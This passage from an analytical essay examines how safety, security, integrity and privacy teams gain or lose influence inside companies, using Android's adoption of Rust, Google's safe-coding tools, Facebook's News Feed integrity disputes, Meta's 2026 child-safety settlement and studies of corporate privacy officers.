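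According to Kern, memory errors caused 76 percent of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24 percent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported shortly before the end of 2025 that the share had fallen below 20 percent that year.

Memory flaws' share of the total can fall because other flaws have become more common, so the counts matter too. The Hacker News (2025) reports 223 memory flaws for 2019 and fewer than 50 for 2024, a drop of more than three quarters. Combined with Kern's percentages, these counts imply about 70 other flaws in 2019 and perhaps as many as 160 in 2024. If the number of other flaws had stayed at 70, memory flaws would have been roughly 40 percent of the 2024 total. Growth in other flaws therefore explains part of the fall in the share, but not the drop in the number of memory flaws.

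Android still needs many fixes, and the monthly total varies widely. *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports 25 flaws for October, while *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports 216 for November.

Rust is probably not the only cause of the decline. Google (2024) found that flaws become rarer as code ages, because people gradually find and fix them. If half the remaining flaws were found and fixed every three years, only a quarter would be left after six. This helps explain how Android improved so quickly while keeping most of its old code, because the team mainly had to stop adding new flaws. Google also used other protections during these years, such as automatic code analysis and sandboxing, which limits the damage a compromised program can do.

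Vander Stoep's comparison of the languages supports the case for Rust. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, and the team had found one potential memory flaw in them, which it fixed before any public release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 historically for C and C++. One flaw is too few for a precise estimate, and people have had much longer to find errors in the older code, but the gap is so large that it would remain after a substantial correction.

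Developers also worked faster. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, which rules out some other explanations. The comparison wasn't an experiment, though, and teams may have chosen Rust for components that were easier to work on.

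Android is a poor test of the security team's influence. Because of the gain in speed, it shows little about whether product teams would have given anything up for security. Users are still safer, and a safety team that can find a change like this one may not need much influence.

### Defaults, budgets and migration

Being helpful won't persuade many developers who prefer the old way of doing things. Someone also needs the authority to make a check mandatory for thousands of people and to refuse code that fails it. Google's leaders didn't have to stop development for ten weeks, as Microsoft's did, but a compulsory check is still a mandate, even though it is applied to code rather than in a launch meeting.

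The company also has to pay before it sees any benefit. Kern describes an upfront investment in safe libraries and their accompanying checks, which becomes cheap once hundreds of applications share the cost. Google then needs only a small team of security engineers to maintain the web tools for many thousands of developers. A single product team would have had little reason to pay for all this, since most of the benefit goes to other teams. Netflix spent heavily too. Semgrep's *Clint Collabs* (2024), a software vendor's event page, reports that Netflix's security team grew from a handful of people to well over 100 during one engineer's 11 years there.

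Moving existing products to the new tools takes separate work. Google exempted some older web components from the rules until someone could rewrite them, much as Microsoft left certain old features in Windows. Android avoided most of this work by concentrating on new code. A safety team can therefore make its case more easily when its problem lies mainly in new work than when it needs old products changed.

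Once the tools are in place, the people who run them have a good deal of power. Google's security and web engineers routinely add new protections to existing applications, often without any work from the teams that own them. Few launch reviewers can change hundreds of products like this. In strategic contingencies theory, the team is highly central because almost every application depends on its work. But the team has also made a frightening problem routine, which under the same theory could weaken its position, as routine would have weakened that of the maintenance engineers in Crozier's tobacco plant. Having prevented flaws may not give the engineers much influence when they want to argue about something else.

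### Audits, training and security champions

Many companies rely on audits and training instead. In *Can security become a routine?* (2017), Poller, Kocksch and colleagues studied a software development group during and after a security audit and training course. Outside consultants attacked the group's product, reported the vulnerabilities they found and taught the developers the course.

The developers understood security better afterwards, but their routines stayed the same. They fixed the reported vulnerabilities during stabilisation, the work of making a product reliable, and continued to develop features as before. Security remained intangible in feature development. The developers agreed that something needed to change but defended the structure that was preventing it.

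This looks like a mild form of decoupling. The developers fixed the flaws the audit found, which presumably made the product safer. But the audit didn't change how they would build the next feature, so they could go on creating similar flaws.

Türpe and Poller (2017) offer an explanation in their work on Scrum, a popular method in which teams work in short cycles from a list of priorities. Scrum is designed to meet explicit requirements and produce as much business value as possible. Security is often an unwritten requirement, and it takes substantial work beyond fixing bugs. Teams therefore tend to put specific requests ahead of it.

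An earlier paper by Poller's group, *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016), describes a year-long study of a security test and its aftermath at a major software vendor. The test again raised awareness, but lasting change was difficult when security had no place in the organisation's structure, such as a person whose job was to represent it. The two papers may well draw on the same fieldwork, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

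One way to fill that gap is with security champions, developers who promote security within their own teams, usually alongside their ordinary work. They know the product, hear about new features early and can raise a problem before anyone has written the code.

Some evidence suggests that this helps. A researcher who took a job as a software engineer at a US company saw its team adopt more secure practices during the fieldwork. Developers with security expertise had worked with their colleagues on the team's own code, showing them how general advice applied to it. The study covered only one company, and the presence of a security researcher may have encouraged the change.

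A little outside help can also improve a team's security. Weir, Blair and colleagues found that one commercial team's security improved significantly after an intervention that took less than two days of a facilitator's time and half a day of the team's. Structured workshops with 19 teams in 11 organisations also had an effect at a reasonable cost. Training may therefore still be useful despite Poller and colleagues' result, and it may work better when developers apply it to their current project and someone in the team keeps bringing it up.

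Champions have less independence than a central security team. Their managers are usually responsible for the product's targets, so a champion may have to choose between reviewing a colleague's design and finishing a feature that counts towards promotion. A team may also stop reviewing designs for security when its champion changes jobs, whereas Google's compiler check for SQL injection runs even if no one on the team still cares about the problem.

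Poller and colleagues concluded that security programmes have to manage organisational change as well as supply expertise and tools. Google did both by building security into developers' tools and changing the rules about which code developers could add.

### When there is no safe alternative

Safe coding works when people already understand a kind of flaw and have an easy alternative to the code that causes it. With SQL injection, a compiler can also check the rule that a database instruction may contain only text from trusted sources. Many harms have no such simple rule. An AI company can block a known category of request with a shared filter, but nobody can write a data type that guarantees a chatbot's answer won't help a fraudster. Reusable fairness tools and the tools that bank risk managers supply can have similar limits.

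Kern extends the method beyond coding mistakes. Most web applications need to encrypt data and check who is making a request, so Google builds both into its shared tools. But this covers only what products have in common. A banking application and a photo editor carry different risks, and someone still has to think about the risks specific to each.

The method would have done little for Andrew Harris at Microsoft, who wanted customers to switch off a popular feature and had no equally convenient substitute to offer. It would also do little about the chatbot that finds addresses from holiday photographs if the only remedy is three more weeks of training. The safety team would then be asking for a delay and would need someone senior to support it.

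## Facebook: integrity teams inside a growth company

Trust and safety teams try to stop people from using an online service to harm others. They write rules about what users may post, build software to find posts that break them, answer users' reports and look for fake accounts. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, calls most of this work "integrity".

Much of an integrity team's work suits the rest of the company. Few people at Facebook would object to a better spam filter, just as few Google developers object to a database library that prevents attacks. But some integrity staff concluded that part of the harm came from the product itself, because the software that chose which posts to show favoured angry and false ones. They could reduce that harm only by changing the News Feed, the personalised scroll of posts where users spent most of their time, and that change might lead people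 to use Facebook less.

### Integrity staff and the growth targets

In 2017 Facebook created Integrity Teams in various parts of the company, and a task force called Common Ground to work on political polarisation. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) reported in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* that the main supporter of this work was Chris Cox, the chief product officer. According to a 2016 internal presentation, Facebook's recommendation tools were responsible for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups. In mid-2018 Common Ground warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth".

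That was a serious drawback in a company that judged most work by growth. Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, found that pay incentives still depended on growth and engagement (how much people visit, like, comment and share). Leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement, and employees whose pay depended on finishing projects learned to drop the ones that met resistance.

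Meta (2023) gave the US Senate a different account in written answers. It said that performance reviews were not based on any single measure, and that it would not consider a group successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. A senator also asked who decides when growth and integrity measures conflict. Meta replied that safety was an important part of how it assessed an app's health, but did not name a person or department.

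### Testing harm and engagement together

To try out a change to the News Feed, engineers switched it on for a small share of users and compared them with users who still had the old version. They measured engagement as well as the harm they hoped to reduce. Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineers from 2016 to 2018, described the process to Hao. If a new model reduced engagement too much, Facebook discarded it. (OpenAI has since run similar tests on ChatGPT.)

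*Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an internal Facebook plan, describes a test by a team that worked on violence. The team wanted to know which of three changes would do most to slow the spread of inflammatory posts in countries at risk of unrest.

- **A speed limit on reshares** would slow down posts that were moving quickly from one user to the next.
- **A depth limit** would reduce the reach of posts that had already gone through two or more reshares.
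- **A change to the ranking formula** would stop the software from favouring posts because it expected people to keep passing them on.

The team planned a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States, giving the changes to 3 percent of users and using another 1 percent as a control group. It would measure inflammatory posts and misinformation alongside what the plan called core growth metrics, including sessions, the number of times people open Facebook.

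With groups this large, analysts can detect a very small fall in visits within weeks. They can also count inflammatory posts, but they can't tell from a month's data whether fewer such posts made a riot less likely. The drawbacks of a safety change are therefore usually easier to measure than its benefits.

Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a file of internal posts by an employee who was leaving in December 2020, includes a simple formula for weighing the two:

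```
goal = engagement − β × prevalence
```

Prevalence is how often users see harmful posts, and β sets how much engagement the company would give up to reduce prevalence. Suppose a change cuts prevalence by 10 percent and engagement by 0.2 percent. If β is 0.05, the reduction in harm is worth 0.5 percent of engagement, so the company should make the change. If β is 0.01, the reduction is worth only 0.1 percent, so it should not.

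A company that refuses any noticeable loss of engagement isn't using this formula, because it would reject a change no matter how much harm the change prevented. Managers do have a reason to be strict, though. Fifty changes that each lowered engagement by 0.2 percent would together lower it by nearly a tenth, and each team would see only its own small share.

### Posts that were "bad for the world"

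In 2020 Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad for the world. Engineers and data scientists then trained a model to predict which posts users would judge this way, and moved those posts lower in the News Feed.

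In early tests, the model reduced the amount of objectionable content people saw, but they also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary called the results good except for the decrease in sessions, which had led the team to try something else. The second version demoted a larger set of posts but pushed each one down less. It left more of the objectionable content in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall, and Facebook approved this version.

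Roose and colleagues don't report how far sessions fell in the first test, so the stronger version might have hurt the company very little or a great deal. Either way, the team had in effect changed its goal from reducing harm to reducing it as far as possible without losing sessions. The staff who built the model did achieve a real improvement in the product, but it didn't require the product team to accept a drop in anything it was measuring.

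Facebook spokesman Joe Osborne replied that the company never made a News Feed change solely because of its effect on time spent, and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over such decisions. His first claim is compatible with the summary, since an effect on visits can settle a close decision without being the only consideration.

### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook had made a much larger change to the News Feed in January 2018, when Zuckerberg announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family over professionally made videos and articles. Research suggested that passively watching or reading these was bad for people's mental health. Hagey and Horwitz obtained the internal points system that Facebook used to measure MSI and described it in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (2021). A like earned one point,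 an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how the people knew one another.

Before that adjustment, a birthday photo with 60 likes would earn 60 points, while a political post with 10 likes and five long, furious comments would earn 160.

Zuckerberg told users to expect the time they spent on Facebook to fall, and it did. Facebook accepted this partly for its users' wellbeing, but also to protect comments and daily use, which it valued more than time spent. Comments and original posts had been declining, and internal documents describe a fear that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. In tests that August, the change slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users.

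The side effects appeared quickly. The chief executive of BuzzFeed, an online publisher, complained that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 percent negative. Both had an interest in reaching more users, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion and blamed the heavy weight the ranking gave to reshared material.

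They focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. The departing employee's posts give a simplified version of how the ranking worked:

```
score = γ₁ × (upstream + γ₂ × downstream)
```

The upstream term covers interactions that the software predicts from the person about to see the post. The downstream term covers interactions it predicts from other people if the post is reshared. Suppose a rumour has 10 upstream points and 20 downstream, while a family photo has 10 upstream and none downstream. If both weights (the γs) are 1, the rumour scores 30 and the photo 10. Halving the downstream weight, γ₂, for every post lowers the rumour's score to 20 and leaves the photo's at 10, without anyone having to judge whether the rumour is true.

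The employee thought this fix was inefficient. If the software can already recognise likely misinformation, engineers can lower γ₁ for those posts alone. Lowering γ₂ also affects harmless posts that people enjoy passing on, so Facebook gives up more engagement for the same reduction in harm. But the staff who planned the *Big Levers* experiment wrote that fact-checkers and classifiers missed a lot in countries at risk of violence, and that changes applying to all content could fill the gap. They also found such changes easier to defend because nobody had to judge individual posts.

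In spring 2020 Facebook removed the downstream boost for posts about politics and health, after tests found that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg extending the change to other kinds of posts and more countries. According to Stepanov's memo to colleagues that April, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could "go broad", and the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

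The wording is Stepanov's, and "material" is open to some interpretation. But data scientists blamed the problem on the same measure the proposal had to protect, so any fix that worked by reducing heated exchanges was likely to fail the test. In August 2021, after the storming of the US Capitol and much criticism, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, an engineering vice president, said that for sensitive subjects the downsides of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

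Even with approval, the demotions might not have lasted. The departing employee believed that Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, including downstream engagement. If so, an engineer who found another signal that brought the demoted posts back would see engagement rise and have a good case for launching the change.

### The public policy department's veto

Facebook reviewed its safety teams' proposed releases as well as its product teams'. Every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees called the process "Eat Your Veggies".

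Public policy staff, who dealt with governments and politicians, had the most influence. They effectively held a veto, rather than the safety team. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, disapproval from their department, which Joel Kaplan led, could end a project. If the departments couldn't agree, the dispute went to Zuckerberg.

A proposal called Sparing Sharing is an example of this escalation. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed Integrity Team, wanted to reduce the reach of content that the most active accounts disproportionately favoured. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts had far more influence over Facebook's ranking than someone who did so with 15. The most active accounts were also much more partisan than average, and some were online for 20 hours a day, which suggested shift work or bots. People familiar with the discussions said that Kaplan asked what would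 happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared enthusiastically to sell cookies. Kaplan didn't remember the example, but said the concern had been for publishers with keen followers.

Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the change, but cut its weight by 80 percent. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the staff not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated by executives' focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics.

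The policy department also had a case, because engineers who change what billions of people read probably should have to explain the change to someone outside their team. Lindsey Shepard, a former marketing director who helped set up the review, said it answered reasonable concerns that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. Facebook had found more such accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait affected conservatives more.

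In *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a departing employee complained that the department that helped judge ranking changes also had to keep politicians friendly. In July 2020, for example, reviewers blocked changes to group recommendations partly because political pages that lost traffic might accuse Facebook of bias before the election. In the comments, one colleague thought Facebook was already removing too much speech, and another feared that the employee's proposals could hasten the company's demise. Gizmodo, which published batches of the leaked documents, found that employees repeatedly blamed a fear of seeming biased for decisions such as shelving a News Feed update.

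Facebook disputed some of the best-known examples. Roose and colleagues reported that policy executives had vetoed a tool that would have told users when they had interacted with false news, because it would mostly have notified people who shared stories from right-wing sites. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of integrity, said the tool had been less effective than hoped and that politics had not been the deciding factor.

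### Emergency measures in the 2020 election

Facebook spent months preparing "break glass" measures, temporary changes to use if the 2020 US presidential election ended in dispute. A few days after the vote, employees showed Zuckerberg that false claims of fraud were spreading widely. He agreed to give more weight to the company's secret quality scores for news publishers, which made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages less visible.

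This is the clearest case of a leadership mandate at Facebook. The safety staff had already prepared the change, and the chief executive ordered it when they presented the evidence, apparently without waiting for an experiment to rule out a loss of engagement. Some employees asked to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Rosen said the company had never planned to make the change permanent.

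The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Facebook rolled back many of its dozens of election safeguards after 6 November. Meta later said that it turned some off responsibly and gradually, as warning signs such as the number of user reports returned to earlier levels. Two months after the rollback, rioters who believed the election had been stolen attacked the Capitol, so Facebook had at least misjudged how long the danger would last. There is still a reasonable argument for ending emergency measures when an emergency ends, since some of them removed posts that the software was less sure had broken a rule.

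The company also dissolved its Civic Integrity team after the election, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. The team had worked to limit interference in elections. Such work can continue without a central team, and Meta said in 2023 that it placed integrity staff inside its app groups so that they could advise during development. This arrangement has the same trade-off as Microsoft's move of security staff into its cloud division.

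Common Ground had already disbanded, and the remaining staff had lost their senior advocate when Cox left Facebook for a time in 2019. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the civic team, became more worried after Facebook dissolved the team, and she left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents. Integrity staff had been able to study what they liked and share their findings with colleagues and even Zuckerberg, sometimes very bluntly. Those findings became much harder to ignore after Haugen gave them to Congress and the press.

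### How Responsible AI came to work on bias

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had helped build the machine learning that selected which adverts and posts Facebook's users saw. In 2018, after a scandal over the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of users' data, Facebook's chief technology officer asked him to start a team to examine how the company's algorithms affected society. The team later became part of a group called Responsible AI.

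Hao describes a team that began with five people and wide freedom to choose its subjects. One early idea was to hide comments expressing extreme views unless a reader chose to open them. Members also hoped the team would one day have a veto over AI projects that broke its guidelines. But the team received few resources, and former employees said money was hard to get for work that didn't help growth.

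In August 2018 President Trump accused Facebook and other technology companies of bias against conservatives. Three weeks later Zuckerberg held his first meeting with Quiñonero since the team began, and wanted to know how to remove bias from the content moderation models. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team got more money and staff. This fits strategic contingencies theory, because the team became important when it could help with an uncertainty its leaders felt. But the team lost much of its freedom to choose what to work on, and it never had a mandate to work on how recommendations spread misinformation.

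The work on bias was valuable in itself. The US housing department accused Facebook of letting its algorithms show housing adverts according to race, and before this project almost nobody had checked the company's thousands of models for bias. The team built a tool called Fairness Flow, which lets engineers compare a model's accuracy for different groups of people, such as speakers with different accents. However, the teams that worked on the News Feed and advertising did not have to use it.

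Definitions of fairness can also conflict. Suppose conservatives post 200 false claims in a week and liberals post 100, and a detector catches half of each, flagging 100 conservative posts and 50 liberal ones. Under the guidelines that the Responsible AI team later wrote, this is fair because the detector treats false claims alike regardless of who posts them. A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's staff instead wanted models to affect both sides equally, which here would mean letting another 50 false conservative claims through or flagging 50 more liberal posts. The researcher said the staff once blocked a detector of medical misinformation because it had noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns.

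A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any such pattern but declined to comment on the record about retraining misinformation models. Facebook said it had built Responsible AI because it was the right thing to do, not to protect growth or get ahead of regulation. It also said that several teams with the relevant expertise shared responsibility for misinformation. Many of Hao's sources were anonymous, and some were unhappy when they left. But the dates of the meeting and the team's expansion support the view that outside pressure determined what the team worked on.

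### The 2026 child-safety trial

In August 2026 four US states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California, accusing it of designing features that addict children and of hiding the harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Former Meta engineer says Instagram took a 'don't ask, don't tell' approach*). Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta consistently put profit before safety. Meta rejected the claims and said the evidence would show its commitment to safety.

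George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, gave more specific testimony. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* that Volichenko had to measure how many teenagers used Take a Break, an opt-in reminder to pause for ten minutes after a long session. About two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users adopted Instagram's tools against excessive use, and fewer than 0.165 percent switched on the reminder and then took the break.

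Instagram considered switching it on for everyone, with the option to turn it off. Volichenko testified that the company refused because it did not want the expected loss in its core metrics. By Volichenko's account, a large part of the reason was fear of a large decline, because several levels of managers would have had to explain it to their own superiors. In contrast, Facebook had measured the fall in visits before deciding what to do with the "bad for the world" model.

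This is one former employee's testimony in a case that never reached a verdict. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, defended its safety record in court and objected to the states' emphasis on how few people used the feature, according to Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026).

Meta settled less than ten days after the trial began. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reported that Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 52 attorneys general, restrict teenagers' late-night access and limit their daily time on its apps. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement also limits likes for teenagers, according to *Meta to pay $17 billion* (Lecher, 2026). The time limits go well beyond what Instagram's own staff had been unable to get, which was a reminder that users could turn off.

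### Does safety pay for itself?

If safety keeps users and advertisers happy, a growth company should want it, and safety teams could gain influence by being useful. Facebook's records contain some support for this. In an internal training video about the 2018 change, an employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that, after years of argument, Facebook stopped giving any weight to the angry emoji. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their level of activity did not change, although people had feared it would drop.

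Other changes did have a downside for the business. The first "bad for the world" model reduced visits, and Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen said that slowing down sharing would reduce profit by a tiny amount (Meyer, 2021). If she is right, such changes cost little, but the company still doesn't earn that money back.

Safety changes might benefit the business over a longer period. A user who grows tired of quarrels may take years to leave, which a month-long experiment can't detect. Even with all the company's data, Facebook's data scientists never fully worked out why engagement had fallen in 2017, so it would be hard to prove that a safety change had kept people from leaving.

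These decisions give less support to the argument that advertisers can push Facebook towards safety. Nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020 came from advertising. Yet in accounts of the disputes over ranking, executives worried about visits, comments and politicians, and none appears to have accepted a loss of engagement to please an advertiser. Advertisers also want a large audience, and they may never notice a harm that doesn't appear next to their adverts.

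Neglecting safety can also lead to costly lawsuits. The settlement's maximum is about a fifth of the company's 2020 revenue, though a smaller share of what it earns now. Nobody can say how much of it Meta would have avoided by switching on a break reminder, since the states' complaints were much broader. The risk of lawsuits would also have been a difficult argument to use inside Instagram, because managers in 2022 would have had to explain a fall in their numbers within weeks, while the settlement came four years later.

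## Privacy offices in the United States and Europe

A privacy office advises a company on what personal data it may collect, how it may use that data and what it must tell the people concerned. It is a safety team in the broad sense. Its position often resembles that of Facebook's integrity staff, because many companies make money from data that the office would prefer they not collect or use.

Two American research projects reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much influence privacy offices have. European law provides for an adviser who can't block a company's decisions but whom the company may not punish for the advice.

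### Privacy officers with access to the board

When the management scholar H. Jeff Smith studied seven American companies in 1994, few paid any attention to privacy, and some ignored the policies they had. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives who run privacy offices at large companies, between 2008 and 2012, and *Privacy in Europe* (2013) describes a very different situation.

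Bamberger and Mulligan began by asking academics, lawyers, regulators, campaigners and journalists which officers were leaders in the field. They then interviewed those officers for up to two and a quarter hours each, read their organisation charts and training materials, and talked to managers and engineers who had to carry out the policies. Mondaq's *Minding the Gap* counts nine companies, presumably for the first American round, since the project had passed 60 interviews by 2013. Bamberger and Mulligan wrote that they did not mean the results to apply to companies in general.

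The American officers sat in senior management and could take a problem to the board. They had a lot of freedom because American privacy law left so many questions open that their superiors didn't know what a good programme would contain. One officer recalled bosses saying they wanted a wonderful privacy programme and adding, "you tell us what that means."

The officers spent about half their time with people outside the company, such as regulators, campaigners and privacy officers at other firms. This was a large part of their value. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had begun to act against uses of data that it considered unfair, even where the company had told customers something about them. Forty-five states had passed laws requiring companies to notify people when their data leaked, so lapses that nobody would once have noticed ended up in the news.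 Boards worried about what regulators and customers would object to next, and an officer who could predict this was helping them.

Strategic contingencies theory would predict that someone in that position has influence. That influence might also last, since regulators and the public keep changing their minds about privacy and the problem never quite becomes routine.

The officers also relied on staff in the business units, because access to the board doesn't change a product by itself. One company had 20 people working only on privacy and another 300 who carried out its policies across the company. A second had 30 to 40 full-time staff and 400 part-time. The junior ones spotted problems and passed them on, and the senior ones wrote policies with the unit's managers. Some companies also gave product teams questionnaires and checkpoints so they could settle simple cases themselves.

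The officers wanted business executives to answer for the results. One described the privacy team's job as helping the business comply, but said that if the team heard anything bad, the officer would call in the auditors. This approach combines the two routes, because product teams get help they can use and know that someone senior may investigate if they ignore it.

Even a respected officer could have trouble getting money. One said a request for $500,000 to research opt-in consent "ain't happening", because hardly anyone outside the profession understood such questions. Under opt-in consent, a company collects data only from people who have agreed first, so it would often have less data.

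Yahoo is the most striking case of changed behaviour in Bamberger and Mulligan's work. They had done more than 100 interviews by 2015, when their book came out and they discussed the case with the privacy law scholar Daniel Solove. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who then went to prison. After lawsuits and a humiliating congressional hearing, the company gave its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights programme. Several years later it fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court.

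The law had not changed in between, so Bamberger and Mulligan credit the staff and the new programme. Yahoo made this change even though fighting a government is risky and expensive. But leaders who had just been through a public disgrace might have fought without the staff or the programme, and Yahoo could resist the agency without collecting any less data for its own purposes.

### Engineers who never met the privacy team

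*Designing Without Privacy* (Waldman 2018) examines whether the officers' policies reached the people who design products. Waldman, a legal scholar and sociologist, interviewed nearly 80 technologists over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, along with 14 lawyers at private firms. The article draws on 40 of these interviews. Waldman found about a third of the interviewees through other interviewees, and found others at technology conferences and through a professional network. Like Bamberger and Mulligan, Waldman did not claim that the sample was representative.

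The privacy officers Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed had talked about earning customers' trust. Most of the engineers Waldman interviewed had a narrower idea of privacy. Some thought it meant telling users what would happen to their data, and others thought it meant encryption. An engineer who thinks privacy means encryption can consider the job done once the data is very hard to steal, even if the company is collecting far more than its users expect.

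Several engineers had never met anyone from a privacy team. Eleven remembered hearing about privacy only when they joined the company, in one case through a five-minute video. Start-ups handled privacy problems like any other task and gave them lower priority than speed and new functions. Many in-house lawyers said they were available but waited for designers to come to them, so a designer who didn't recognise a privacy problem would never bring it up.

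Google had roughly the structure that Bamberger and Mulligan's officers favoured. It created a privacy team in 2010 after several failures, and members of the team were supposed to work inside design groups. But former employees told Waldman that the team behaved more like a separate department that cleared products at the end and mainly asked whether anyone could hack them. One recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead." Three interviewees had the impression that the team didn't want to get in the way.

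Compiler checks like Google's can't detect whether people would object to a feature that records where they go, so someone has to raise the question while the feature is still being designed.

### A busy privacy office

Engineers can describe only part of what privacy staff do. Waldman's later and larger study, *Industry Unbound*, took nearly four years and covered privacy staff as well as engineers. It combined interviews with surveys of privacy professionals and engineers, a review of internal procedures and observation of design work. In a Jotwell review, the legal scholar Paul Ohm puts the number of interviews at 125 and calls the book a "respectful corrective" to the earlier research.

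Waldman found that many privacy staff cared about protecting privacy, but executives set their agendas, moved money away from them and kept them in separate departments. *Plus ça change*, another review of the book, by Cofone and Lalande, says companies tended to leave privacy professionals and lawyers out of much of product development. Colleagues sometimes thought they lacked the technical skill to help, and sometimes saw them as an obstacle to innovation. Staff who wanted to advance learned to be "team players".

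In an interview with Solove, Waldman described spending more than a week with the privacy team of a medium-sized technology company. The team had produced a very large number of reports, policies and reviews, nearly all about giving users more choice. Its "comprehensive" review of the company's products looked only at their privacy policies, consent buttons and cookie notices. Yet team members talked about privacy much more broadly when they explained why they had gone into the field.

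A clearer consent button helps some users, but it also lets the company keep collecting the same data, with better documentation. This is roughly what Waldman means by saying that companies draw privacy staff into serving data collection. The staff are busy and can sincerely say they are improving matters, but nobody has asked them whether the company needs the data.

Waldman saw something similar happen to privacy impact assessments, which are written studies of how a project could affect people's privacy. At two companies, the assessments had shrunk to a small chart on engineers' desks, and at one of them engineers had instructions to "just check 'no'" in every box. The staff who wrote the chart said they had to make things easy for engineers who didn't understand privacy. This is close to pure decoupling, which researchers have also found in AI ethics work. Waldman added that privacy professionals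 at these companies described the assessments as a way to find risks to the company, such as lawsuits, although they were meant to find risks to customers.

Privacy staff can also limit themselves. Ohm highlights what Waldman calls the access trap, the belief that advocates should choose their battles because constant complaints will get them shut out of decisions. Similarly, IAPP's *Exploring High-Level Talks and Risks for Privacy Officers* (2013) reports that Bamberger and Mulligan's interviewees saw particular risks in trying to make privacy part of a company's high-level deliberations. Letting small matters go is sensible, but outsiders, and after enough years perhaps even the adviser, can't easily tell whether the adviser is saving a complaint for something important or has stopped complaining.

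### How far the interviewees explain the disagreement

The studies differ largely because they interviewed different people. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out the most admired privacy officers and asked them how they worked, which was bound to produce an encouraging account. Waldman's 2018 article relied on engineers, including some at start-ups that had hardly thought about privacy. A privacy officer can truthfully report having 300 people in the business units even if an engineer at the same company has never met one.

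The companies also differed. Bamberger and Mulligan studied companies from many industries, including some traditional industries and some with their own privacy laws. Waldman concentrated on technology companies, many of which depend on personal data for their income. When a privacy officer asks for less data collection, a manufacturer probably has less to lose than a company that sells targeted advertising.

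Both methods can also miss evidence. An engineer who has never spoken to the privacy team may still work within limits the team set, and Waldman's interviews could have missed such limits. Bamberger and Mulligan could have missed policies that nobody used, although their conversations with engineers and managers would have caught some of them.

These allowances don't explain all of the disagreement. Google had privacy staff who were meant to work with designers, yet its former employees still described box-checking, so that structure is evidently not enough by itself. *Industry Unbound* covered privacy professionals as well as engineers, so the disagreement can't all come from talking to people in different jobs.

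Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Both studies describe companies that treat privacy as a risk to manage. Bamberger and Mulligan see this as progress because it brings privacy to the board's attention and into the company's audits. Waldman sees it as replacing concern about the risk to customers with concern about the risk to the company. The two risks coincide when a data leak makes the news, but not when a company collects more data than its customers would want and nobody finds out.

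Neither study counts delayed launches, abandoned features or lost revenue, so neither shows precisely what privacy offices changed when the change hurt the product. Waldman's examples of bad design include Pokémon Go, a game that had full access to many players' Google accounts when it first came out. This example shows that companies release such products, but not that a strong privacy office would have failed to prevent it. A better test would be to interview the privacy officer and a random sample of engineers at the same company, then review its launch records.

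For now, Waldman is probably the better guide to what reaches the product at a technology company, while Bamberger and Mulligan are better on how a privacy officer gets listened to. Solove, who interviewed both sides, still thinks privacy programmes are generally good. Waldman also found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into their designs, which gives some support to Solove's view.

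### The European data protection officer

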